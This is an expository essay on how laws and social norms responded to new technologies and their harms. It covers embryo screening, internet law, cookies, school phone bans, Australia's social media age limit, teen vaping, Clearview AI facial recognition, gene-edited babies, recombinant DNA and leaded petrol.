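American companies now sell a much broader embryo test than PGD, the test that helped British scientists in 1990. PGD usually looks for a single faulty gene or chromosome. Polygenic screening adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate an embryo's chance of developing a condition such as diabetes, or its likely height or intelligence. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that the company Nucleus Genomics offers screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predictions of traits including intelligence.

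Polygenic scores can sound more useful than they are. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (Cohn, Barlevy and Lázaro-Muñoz, 2026) reviewed 54 articles and found repeated concern that companies emphasise relative risk. For example, if a disease affects one person in 200, a company can advertise a "50% risk reduction" when the chance has fallen from 0.5% to 0.25%, which would prevent one case in every 400 children. The scores are also less accurate for embryos of non-European ancestry.

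Professional societies have warned that polygenic screening is not ready for clinical use. Supporters, some of whom work for the companies, cite studies that estimate large reductions in risk and argue that well-informed parents should be free to choose. But those estimates come from data on people already alive, not from following children who were selected as embryos. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, published in September 2026, does not support using polygenic screening on its own in everyday care.

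The companies' marketing is easy to see, but it is much harder to track how widely parents use polygenic scores to choose embryos. Clinics' reports to the CDC were designed to measure how often treatment succeeds, which doesn't show why parents chose one embryo over another. Unlike the first IVF birth, the birth of a child chosen by polygenic score is unlikely to make the news.

Few rules apply to embryo screening in the United States. The FDA claimed authority in 2001 over altering embryos, but screening only helps parents choose among them. No federal rule requires a company to prove, before selling its scores, that they predict children's health. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's watchdog, found that Nucleus had overstated how accurately it predicts disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour. It recommended changes but cannot impose them, and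 Nucleus said it would appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) urges governments to consider a ban, with possible later exceptions for serious late-onset diseases.

British clinics cannot offer this kind of selection because the law allows them to test embryos for only a few purposes, mainly to avoid serious inherited conditions. Parliament created the licensing system for IVF in 1990, so it was already in place when such selection became available.

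American parents will struggle to find out whether an embryo's score was wrong. A low score means a lower chance of disease, so one sick child would not disprove it, and nobody can know how the rejected embryos would have turned out. Researchers would have to follow thousands of children for decades. For a disease that usually appears at 60, they will not know until the 2080s whether the scores parents used in 2026 were right.

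## Did rules and norms keep up with the internet, the smartphone and the e-cigarette?

The internet, the smartphone and the e-cigarette each spread widely within years, so legislators had much less time than they had with electricity or the car. Even so, Congress passed its most important internet law very early, in February 1996, when fewer than a fifth of Americans were online. But the current wave of state laws against phones in classrooms began only in 2023, in Florida, 16 years after the first iPhone.

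### Two early internet laws

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996 in response to two court rulings. In 1991 a federal court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter that it carried but had not reviewed. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, another online service, could be liable for a user's message because it removed some offensive posts and so resembled a publisher. A company was therefore legally safer if it moderated nothing. Section 230 removed that incentive by barring courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and by protecting services that delete material in good faith.

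Congress also meant to protect the internet's growth. The Act's stated aims include a free market for the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". A small company could now host millions of posts without checking each one, which made review sites, video sites and social networks much cheaper to run. In 1997 a federal appeals court extended the protection to services that knew about a defamatory post and left it up, which removed an important legal reason to act on complaints.

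Section 230 solved a real problem, but it also settled who would be legally responsible for harmful posts before social networks had recommendation algorithms. Companies then built their businesses on the law's protection, and the law itself became entrenched, in Collingridge's terms. Congress has made only one major cut to that protection, in 2018, for sites that facilitate sex trafficking. The European Union also acted early, but the rule it adopted in 2000 was narrower. Under that rule, a host can lose its protection if it knows about illegal material and does not remove it promptly. Passing Section 230 early was less of a mistake than passing it without setting a date to reconsider it.

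In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined about 1,400 websites and found that 89% of those aimed at children collected personal information from them, while fewer than one in ten gave parents any control. Within months, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which took effect in 2000 and required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13.

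A website for a general audience had to comply only if it actually knew that a user was under 13, so companies had a reason not to find out. Social networks later set their minimum age at 13 and asked new users for a date of birth, which any child could make up. Edward Markey, who sponsored the bill in the House, had wanted the limit to be 16. Thirteen remained the usual standard for more than two decades, although Congress had chosen it for data collection, years before social networks existed in their present form.

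### Cookies, from 1994 to 2018

The web spread visibly, but few people could see that websites were tracking them. A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads on the next visit. According to Taipei Times (2001), Lou Montulli, a 24-year-old programmer at the company that became Netscape, devised the cookie in June 1994. Until then a website had no automatic way to recognise a returning visitor, so a shopper had to complete a purchase in a single visit.

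Tracking came from a use of cookies that Montulli had not foreseen. When a newspaper's page includes an advertisement from another company's server, that server can send its own cookie, which engineers call a third-party cookie, along with the image. If the reader then opens a medical site that carries the same company's advertisements, the browser returns the cookie, and the company can connect the two visits. The reader may never have heard of the company that recorded them.

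Browsers accepted cookies by default without telling users. According to History of Information's *Louis Montulli II Invents the HTTP Cookie*, the public learned about them from a Financial Times article of 12 February 1996. In a World Wide Web Consortium slide, *The Problem (pre-1996)*, Daly writes that before then "only the geeks" knew cookies were there.

In the same month as the newspaper article, a small group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, identified third-party cookies as a serious threat to privacy. In the standard it published in February 1997, the group told browser makers to reject these cookies, or at least to block them by default. Advertising networks had by then built businesses on them and protested strongly, and the big browser makers kept allowing them.

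Montulli co-wrote the standard, but Kihn (2019) reports that in 1996 he decided on his own that Netscape's browser would not block third-party cookies by default. He later explained that advertisers would otherwise have found less visible ways to track people. He reasoned that anyone could inspect a cookie, and that a company tracking people across much of the web would be too large to hide from the public or governments.

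Experts understood the harm while the technology was less than two years old, and changing a default setting would have been easy, so Collingridge's dilemma does not explain what went wrong here. The engineers could only recommend a standard, and nobody with the power to enforce it did. The default mattered a great deal because few people change default settings. An early study of more than a billion page views found that users rejected fewer than 1% of cookies, though many users probably did not know they could reject them.

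Montulli was partly right about large companies. In 2000, news that the advertising company DoubleClick had merged with a firm that held records of consumers' names and purchases led to a federal investigation. DoubleClick shelved its plan to combine the records, but other uses of tracking continued.

A 2002 European directive required websites to tell users about cookies and let them refuse, and a 2009 amendment required consent for most cookies. The General Data Protection Regulation, which applied from 25 May 2018, set a stricter standard of consent and allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The first rule therefore came six years after the Financial Times article, but it took 22 years to get a rule with penalties that a large company would fear.

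Even the 2018 law had a limited early effect. The economists Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites' use of outside technology suppliers fell by about 15% just after the law took effect, then returned to its earlier level by the end of the year. France began imposing large fines over cookies in 2020. Consent banners made tracking visible to nearly everyone, but they left each visitor to make a decision that the browser would have made once under the 1997 standard.

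### Phone manners and school rules

Adults worked out phone manners largely by themselves. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, about three-quarters of Americans thought it was fine to use a phone on public transport, but about one in twenty thought it was fine in a cinema or a meeting. People learn such rules quickly because the annoyance is immediate and the person causing it is nearby. But agreement did not always change behaviour. In the same survey, 82% said that phone use at social gatherings hurt the conversation at least occasionally, while 89% of phone owners had used theirs at their most recent gathering.

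Many American schools restricted phone use early, then dropped the restriction as families came to depend on phones. Federal surveys found that 91% of public schools prohibited non-academic phone use in 2009–10, when few pupils had smartphones. The share fell to 66% in 2015–16, then rose to 77% in 2019–20. New York City lifted its ban in 2015, partly because parents wanted to reach their children.

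Laws on phones in schools then spread faster than the phone itself had. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reports that 31 states and the District of Columbia had acted by the start of the 2025–26 school year. By late October 2026, at least 40 states and the District required school districts to ban or restrict phones, according to the regularly updated article *Which States Ban or Restrict Cellphones in Schools?* (Prothero, Langreo and Klein, 2024). Education Week (2025) describes the movement as a rare point of agreement between Republicans and Democrats.

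Other countries moved just as quickly. *To ban or not to ban?* (2025), from UNESCO's GEM Report team, lists national bans in 60 education systems at the end of 2023 and 79 a year later. By March 2026 the team's count had reached 114, or 58% of countries, according to Business Today (2026).

Most of these rules came before good evidence about their effects. The economist David Figlio told Chalkbeat that the available evidence was "largely people's hunches" (*A new study confirms a hunch*, 2025).

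### What school phone bans have done

*The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far. It compares 4,600 schools that used lockable pouches, in which pupils must keep their phones during the school day, with other schools across the country (Education Week, 2026). Schools adopted the pouches in different years, so the researchers could compare the change at each adopting school with the change over the same period at schools without them. This design, called staggered difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected all schools alike.

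The pouches reduced phone use. The share of students using phones in class for non-academic purposes fell from 61% to 13%, according to Whiteboard Advisors, and location signals from phones at the schools also fell. But average effects on test scores were close to zero. High schools saw modest gains, mainly in maths, while middle schools saw small losses. Co-author Brian Jacob suggested to the University of Michigan's Ford School that students may have gone back to older distractions such as passing notes and daydreaming.

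In the first year of strict school phone bans, students' well-being fell and disciplinary incidents rose. Both effects then faded, and well-being rose above its starting level. City Journal's *Do School Phone Bans Work?* reports a second-year gain in well-being of 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. A government that judged the policy after one year would have reached the wrong conclusion about well-being. The researchers found little effect on attendance, self-reported attention or online bullying. Many of the comparison schools probably had phone rules of their own, so the study mainly compares a strict ban with weaker rules rather than with no rules.

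Figlio and Umut Özek studied a large Florida district that banned phones for the whole school day. They too found more discipline at first, with a rise in suspensions, but they also found modest improvements in test scores in the second year. The national study is the better guide to what most schools should expect, because this one covers a single district.

Research elsewhere is also mixed. *A Ban on Mobile Phones in Schools Is Not a Universal Solution* (2026), from the Czech research team IRTIS, analysed data from 21 countries and linked bans to less distraction, but in several countries it also linked them to more disruption in class and weaker maths performance. Such comparisons cannot show whether bans caused disruption or disorderly schools were more likely to adopt bans. In England, Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared pupils at 30 schools and found that those at schools with strict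 phone rules had no better mental well-being. These pupils used their phones less during school hours, but not meaningfully less over the whole day.

### Australia's age limit

Australia has extended restrictions beyond the classroom, and since 10 December 2025 it has required ten services, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. Companies removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. That is more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates or belonged to people outside that age group.

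Surveys of children show a much smaller change. The regulator that enforces the law, eSafety, followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from shortly before the law took effect until about three months afterwards (*Early days, early insights*, 2026).

| Measure | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted service | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted service in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
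| Children who said most people their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had recently used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Account ownership fell by about a fifth, but use barely fell, partly because children can watch many videos without logging in. The most common reason children gave for still having an account was that the service had not yet asked them to confirm their age (50.2%). Another 18.2% said the service had estimated their age wrongly. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being or offline activities.

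The survey has no comparison group, because the law applied to the whole country at once. Children may also be less willing to admit having accounts after the law than before it. But they were a few months older at the second survey and would normally have had more accounts, so the law's effect could be larger than the figures show. A later study is consistent with the regulator's, finding that 85% of Australians aged 12 to 15 were still using social media six months after the law took effect, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*.

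The change in what children and parents expect other families to do may matter more than the early fall in accounts. A parent who is alone in forbidding social media risks isolating her child, so each family may allow something that most would prefer no child had. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found a similar trap among American university students, who wanted payment to give up TikTok alone but would on average pay to have everyone at their university, themselves included, give it up. Users can settle cinema manners among themselves, but a family cannot take its child's friends off a network, and a law can help by changing what everyone expects the others to do.

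The growing number of parents who did not know about their child's use is a warning that an age limit companies enforce weakly can make use less visible to the adults best placed to notice trouble.

Enforcement has been slow. By March 2026, the regulator, eSafety, was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, but it cannot issue fines itself and must prove in court that a company failed to take reasonable steps, according to its *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* (2026). In October the communications minister told Bloomberg she expected legal action against all five, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台* (2026). By then the government had doubled the maximum fine to A$109.2 million and allowed the regulator to question companies' current and former employees. *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children* (de Guzman, 2026) reports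 that Meta also faces a class action there.

Unlike Section 230, the Australian law requires an independent review within two years of taking effect. The regulator also plans to keep surveying the same families until late 2027.

### The dispute over teenage mental health

Supporters of these laws often argue that phones and social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health, but researchers still dispute this claim. American surveys do show a large decline. The share of high school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021, then fell to 53% in 2023.

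The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that childhood moved onto smartphones between about 2010 and 2015, and that this explains why teenagers' mental health declined similarly in several countries at about the same time. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in a review in *Nature* that most of the evidence is correlational, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to use social media more. Orben and Przybylski (2019) used surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being.

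A weak correlation between individuals does not show that social media is harmless. If social media replaced afternoons with friends for a whole class, a girl who never opened an account would lose those afternoons too, and comparing her with her classmates would miss the harm. Testing for this requires comparing whole groups, which was possible with Facebook because it opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) found that students' mental health worsened after Facebook reached their college.

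That is good evidence that a social network can do harm, but it concerns university students and a much older version of Facebook. It does not show how much of the later decline among teenagers came from phones. A 2023 report by the US National Academies concluded that existing research did not establish that social media had changed adolescent health across the population. Social media probably harms some teenagers, but its share of the overall decline is unknown.

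Gradual spread also helps people learn about a technology because researchers can compare places that get it early with places that get it later, as the college study shows. Smartphones reached most American teenagers within a few years, leaving few similar groups without them. The later studies of school pouches worked because schools adopted the pouches at different times.

### How a yearly survey caught the rise in vaping

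E-cigarettes reached the American market in about 2007. The US government already had a way to count young users through its National Youth Tobacco Survey, which has run annually and included e-cigarettes since 2011. The survey questions roughly 20,000 middle and high school students in most years. Its main measure is whether a student has used a product in the past 30 days.

| Year | High school students who had vaped in the past 30 days | Events |
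|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | |
| 2015 | 16.0% | Juul goes on sale |
| 2016 | 11.3% | The FDA gains authority over e-cigarettes |
| 2017 | 11.7% | The FDA postpones its deadline for product applications |
| 2018 | 20.8% | The FDA declares an epidemic |
| 2019 | 27.5% | Lung-injury outbreak; national minimum age becomes 21 |
| 2020 | 19.6% | Federal limits on flavoured cartridges |
| 2021 | 11.3% | Many students answer at home |
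| 2022 | 14.1% | |
| 2023 | 10.0% | |
| 2024 | 7.8% | |

Vaping among students nearly doubled between the spring surveys of 2017 and 2018, as students took up Juul, a small device that delivered a lot of nicotine and was easy to hide. Teachers found the devices in school toilets, and sales figures showed Juul's growth, but neither could show how many teenagers nationwide were vaping. The survey measured this and had data from earlier years for comparison.

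The FDA changed course quickly. In July 2017, after the survey had shown a fall in teenage vaping, it postponed until 2022 the deadline for manufacturers to apply for permission to keep their e-cigarettes on the market. In September 2018, after seeing preliminary figures from the new survey, its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, called teenage vaping an epidemic and gave the makers of five leading brands 60 days to explain how they would address it. In 2019 a federal judge ruled, in a case brought by doctors' and health groups, that the FDA had postponed the deadline unlawfully. Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco products to 21 that December, and in January 2020 the FDA announced that it would act against cartridges in flavours other than tobacco and menthol.

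National rules therefore came less than two years after the survey that recorded the surge. Surveys had also recorded a tenfold rise in vaping among high school students between 2011 and 2015, but the FDA gained authority over e-cigarettes only in 2016. The later survey led to a faster response because the agency by then had the power to act on it. Officials also did not have to prove that vaping had made anyone ill, because they already regarded nicotine use by children as a harm. A count of young users was enough to show that harm, whereas a count of teenagers with smartphones would not show that anything was wrong.

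This kind of warning depends on continued funding. In April 2025 the federal health department laid off the staff of the office that ran the survey jointly with the FDA.

### Why vaping fell

The pandemic cannot explain the first drop, from 27.5% to 19.6%, because students had not yet been sent home. The 2019 survey ran from February to May, and the 2020 survey from mid-January to mid-March, stopping when schools closed.

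Several other things happened between those two surveys. In the summer of 2019, doctors in Wisconsin and Illinois reported clusters of young people with severe lung damage after vaping. By February 2020 the outbreak had hospitalised or killed about 2,800 people, including 68 confirmed deaths. Investigators linked most cases to vitamin E acetate, an additive in illicit cannabis products, rather than to ordinary nicotine e-cigarettes, but frightened teenagers may not have made that distinction. Juul also stopped selling its fruit flavours online in October and its mint flavour in November. The new minimum age became law in December.

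The federal limits on flavours are a weak explanation for the first fall, because enforcement began on 6 February, after the 2020 survey had started. The limits also did not cover flavoured disposable devices, and the share of high school vapers who used disposables rose from 2.4% in 2019 to 26.5% in 2020.

Another survey suggests that less of the fall may have happened by then. Monitoring the Future, a long-running study of American students, found that 25.5% of those in their last year of school had vaped nicotine in the past month in 2019, and 24.7% in early 2020, which looks more like a pause than a fall. Both surveys found lower use in later years.

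The pandemic probably also reduced vaping after March 2020, since students at home had fewer chances to share devices or buy them from classmates. The very low figure for 2021 exaggerates this effect, because students who answered the survey at home reported much less vaping than those who answered at school. But use kept falling after schools reopened, and by 2024 it was less than a third of its 2019 level. The outbreak, the loss of Juul's popular flavours, the higher age limit and the pandemic all tended to reduce vaping, and the data cannot separate their effects.

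Teenagers did not go back to cigarettes in large numbers. The share of high school students who smoked fell from 8.1% in 2018 to 1.7% in 2024. But the quick response to teenage vaping may have harmed adult smokers, who were getting less attention. Many smokers use e-cigarettes to quit, and Friedman and colleagues found that state and local limits on flavours increased cigarette sales.

### Harms noticed quickly and slowly

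| Harm | When outsiders noticed it | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Lung injuries from vaping | Within months | Health warnings and temporary state bans in autumn 2019 |
| Surge in teenage vaping | Within about a year | National rules in 2019 and 2020 |
| Collection of children's data | Within a few years | Federal law in 1998 |
| Tracking by third-party cookies | Within about two years | European rules in 2002, with large penalties from 2018 |
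| Distraction by phones in class | Almost at once | Early school rules, later relaxed; state laws from 2023 |
| Possible harm to teenagers' mental health | After several years, with the cause still disputed | Australian age limit from December 2025 |

Doctors noticed the lung injuries fastest because the patients were young, the illness was severe and it followed soon after use. The effects of inhaling e-cigarette vapour for decades remain unknown because few people have done so yet. Tracking caused no symptoms, and most people learned of it from journalists and engineers. Surveys showed the decline in teenagers' mental health, but that decline has many possible causes.

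Noticing a problem early did not reliably lead to an early rule. Teachers could see phones distracting pupils in every lesson, yet many schools relaxed their bans while phones were spreading fastest. Congress acted in the same year that the FTC counted websites collecting children's data, when few established companies had much to lose. Advertisers had far more to lose from a ban on third-party cookies, and head teachers who took away phones had to answer to parents who wanted to reach their children.

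## What happened when a technology or its harm was hidden?

Websites used cookies for less than two years before the public heard about them. Other technologies, or the damage they did, stayed hidden for longer. American police officers used Clearview AI's facial recognition without telling the public, and often without telling their own chiefs. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed the world's first gene-edited babies only after they were born. Leaded petrol was sold openly for decades before regulators acted on the lead it left in people's blood.

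### How Clearview AI reached the police

Clearview AI, a New York company, runs a search engine for faces. Hamilton's appeals court opinion *In re Clearview AI* (2026) explains that the company copies photographs from public websites and uses AI to turn each face into a set of measurements. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's name, friends, religion or politics.

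Clearview started in 2017 under another name and turned to facial recognition a year later, according to a 2021 investigation by BuzzFeed News. Police departments usually leave public records when they buy software, but Clearview also went straight to individual officers, offering free trials to seemingly anyone with a government email address. Between summer 2019 and February 2020, officers could sign up without a superior's approval, and the company encouraged them to try the app on friends and family.

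The New York Times exposed Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, in mid-January 2020. Clearview's database then held more than 3 billion images, according to Axios' *Clearview brings privacy concerns from facial recognition into focus* (2020). Some of the evidence came from public records requests. MuckRock's *Clearview AI facial recognition records* describes emails from Clifton, New Jersey, where officers liked that they could search for people in the field without telling them. New Jersey's attorney general learned from the Times article that officers in his state were using the app and that Clearview was using his image to sell it, according to the digital rights group EFF.

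Clearview told the Times that it had more than 600 law enforcement customers. Data that BuzzFeed News later obtained from an anonymous source listed 1,803 public agencies whose employees had used or tested the app before February 2020, including police forces, the Air Force and public schools. Together they had run almost 340,000 searches, though some were demonstrations or officers looking up colleagues. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed the data. When reporters contacted the agencies, 337 confirmed that staff had used or tested the app, 210 denied it and most did not answer.

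Sixty-nine organisations first denied any use of a facial recognition app, then found it when they looked again. A police captain in Chula Vista, California, insisted that officers could not sign up on their own, then discovered that several had. A ban is also hard to enforce when nobody knows who has an account. Officers in Alameda, California, kept using the app after the city banned facial recognition in December 2019.

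### What the exposé changed

Some reactions were quick. New Jersey barred its police from using Clearview's app that same month, and Twitter told Clearview to stop copying its photos (Schneier, 2020, *Clearview AI and Facial Recognition*). After March 2020, Clearview began requiring a superior's approval for free trials. The Los Angeles police banned commercial facial recognition in November 2020, after BuzzFeed News asked about nearly 475 searches by their officers.

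The most important American limit on Clearview came from a 2008 Illinois law that requires companies to get people's written consent before collecting their faceprints. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under that law in May 2020 and settled two years later, on terms set out in the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*. Clearview may never again give most private companies or individuals in the United States access to its database. It also had to stop giving officers trials without their employers' knowledge, and to keep Illinois state and local agencies off the system for five years. The exposé made the lawsuit possible, because nobody could have sued a company they had never heard of, but the suit also relied on a law passed nine years before Clearview started.

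The settlement changed little for Clearview. Business Insider reported that more than 200 private entities had once had access, including staff at Walmart and Bank of America. But the company had already committed in 2021 to serving only law enforcement, and its lawyer called the deal a "huge win" that required no change to its business model, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU*. The settlement did not affect federal contracts. In a separate class action, Clearview agreed to pay the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company. The appeals court threw out that settlement in July 2026 because residents of most states had no representative of their own when the lawyers divided the money.

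Regulators abroad went further, with mixed success. Clearview left Canada while privacy commissioners were investigating it, according to Energeticcity.ca's *Clearview AI loses B.C. appeal of findings over facial recognition privacy breaches* (2026). In February 2026, an appeal court upheld British Columbia's order that Clearview stop collecting residents' facial data and make best efforts to delete what it had, according to Carters' *B.C. Court of Appeal Upholds Privacy Order Against Clearview AI* (2026). Clearview has asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the case.

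French, Greek, Italian and Dutch regulators have fined Clearview AI nearly €100 million in total, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The Austrian privacy group noyb, which filed the complaint, says that Clearview neither challenged nor obeyed these decisions, and that the regulators found no way to enforce them.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (ICO, 2025) reports a ruling that British data protection law covers the company even though it serves foreign police forces. Clearview is still fighting the case. It argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Deletion would remove the photographs Clearview's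 product depends on, which a fine leaves in place.

### Clearview in 2026

American police use of Clearview AI kept growing after the exposé. The company claimed 3,100 law enforcement agencies as users by March 2021. It said police had run one million searches by March 2023 and two million by mid-2024, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI* cites the company's count of more than 70 billion images now in its database, over twenty times as many as in January 2020, and lists the FBI and Army special forces among the company's users. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has a $9.2 million contract with the company, according to ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026).

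Exposure therefore limited Clearview's spread but did not reverse it. The company lost its private customers and the Canadian market, while American police and federal agencies used it more. Without the ban on private sales, shops and banks might now routinely identify the people who walk in, although other services, such as PimEyes, sell face searches to the public. The growth figures come mostly from Clearview, which has an interest in appearing popular, but the federal contracts are publicly documented.

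Officials can also see more of the app's use than they could in 2019. In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection agreed to pay $225,000 for 15 one-year Clearview licences. The contract requires monthly reports of each user's name and number of searches, according to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*. But the agency has published no privacy assessment specific to Clearview. Kimery (2026) found in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that another federal agency, the Bureau of Indian Affairs, was using the app months before it posted a public notice about buying it.

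People usually don't see the facial recognition searches that affect them. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) recounts how police in West Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition to look for a woman who had withdrawn money with a fake military ID. The software picked out a Tennessee grandmother with "similar features". West Fargo police, who use Clearview, sent the lead to police in neighbouring Fargo, and the grandmother was jailed. Fargo's police chief later said that his department "would not have allowed" the technology.

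### Gene-edited babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, hid an experiment in which his team used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, on embryos created by IVF. The team tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The fathers had HIV, but clinics could already safely prevent fathers from passing on the virus, so the children stood to gain little. The team also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and one of the twins born from the experiment kept a working copy of the gene.

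MIT Technology Review found the project in a clinical trial registry and reported it on 25 November 2018, when the gene-edited twins were about a month old. A second pregnancy had already begun. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 had called it irresponsible to start such a pregnancy before researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines from 2003 barred implanting research embryos but set no criminal penalty. Chinese investigators later concluded that the project's ethics approval was forged.

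The experiment was less secret than it first appeared. Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plan, and some tried to talk him out of it. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello, who advised He Jiankui's company, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018. According to emails obtained by the Associated Press, Mello objected privately but stayed on as an adviser until the news broke. Stanford investigated its researchers who had been in contact with He Jiankui and cleared them of misconduct. One difficulty was that a foreign scientist who heard of the plan had no obvious authority to report it to.

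After the news came out, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and from March 2021 China's criminal law covered implanting gene-edited embryos. Neither the sentence nor the law could undo the changes to the three children, who may pass them on to their own children.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists were much more open about an earlier genetic technique, which joined DNA from different sources to make recombinant DNA. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack heard of the plan and phoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

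By 1973 other researchers had made the technique much easier. That September, *Science* published a letter from scientists who had discussed the risks at a conference. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a stronger letter, asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from tumour viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The best-known laboratories appear to have complied.

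About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how work could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. A low-risk experiment needed only ordinary laboratory hygiene, while a riskier one needed a sealed laboratory or bacteria weakened so they could not survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued guidelines based on these ideas for the laboratories it funded.

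| | Recombinant DNA | Gene-edited babies |
|---|---|---|
| When other scientists knew | From 1971 | By 2018 at the latest |
| When the public could know | 1973 and 1974 | November 2018 |
| State of the work by then | A few laboratories had the technique and had postponed the most worrying experiments | Twins born, second pregnancy under way |
| What people could still change | Which experiments to do, with which bacteria and behind what barriers | Only penalties and rules for later cases |
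| Official response | NIH guidelines in 1976 | Prison sentence in 2019, criminal law in 2021 |

In both cases scientists heard of the work before the public did. A private objection was enough in 1971 because Berg listened to it, but in 2018 a private objection failed and nobody took the matter further. The 1974 letter reached people while their decisions could still affect the research. The guidelines were easy to revise, and the NIH relaxed them substantially from 1979 as researchers gained experience and saw no signs of the feared harm.

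That good record does not prove that the Asilomar guidelines worked, because the experiments may never have been very dangerous. The circumstances were also unusually favourable, since few laboratories could do the research and most relied on public grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies, which were only beginning to take an interest in it. Berg later doubted that a similar meeting would succeed on an issue in which companies already had a large stake.

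### Who was missing at Asilomar

Critics object that the scientists invited mainly one another, and most participants were molecular biologists. A few lawyers spoke and 16 journalists attended, but no one represented laboratory workers or the people who lived near the laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists were making public policy in private. The scientists also had a reason to want modest rules, since Congress might not write its own if they showed convincingly that they could restrain themselves.

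The organisers also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. This limit made agreement possible in three and a half days, but the historian of science J. Benjamin Hurlbut has argued that it also let scientists decide which questions about their work deserved public attention. Forty-three years later, He Jiankui forced the world to confront human genetic alteration, one of the subjects the organisers had left out. In 2019 Berg joined other scientists in calling for an international moratorium on gene-edited babies.

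Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, weaken the case for leaving the public out of such decisions. In 1976 the city council suspended the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides, then recommended allowing the research with some extra precautions. The openness of the Asilomar conference had given scientists time to act, but people outside the conference had to find their own way to take part in the decision.

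### Leaded petrol

The first harm from leaded petrol was obvious. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, some after violent hallucinations, and dozens more fell ill. New York City banned the fuel within days, and the manufacturer, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, suspended sales in May 1925.

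A federal committee then studied 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, for only a few months. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. The committee warned that wider use over a longer period might prove more dangerous and asked the government to fund continued research, but the government never did.

The workers' deaths had drawn attention to the danger inside the factories rather than the danger to the public. Factories could protect workers from concentrated tetraethyl lead with better ventilation and handling, and as they did, the most visible evidence against the product disappeared. The public was in danger from breathing and swallowing small amounts of lead for years. A child who lost a few IQ points showed no symptom that a doctor would connect with car exhaust.

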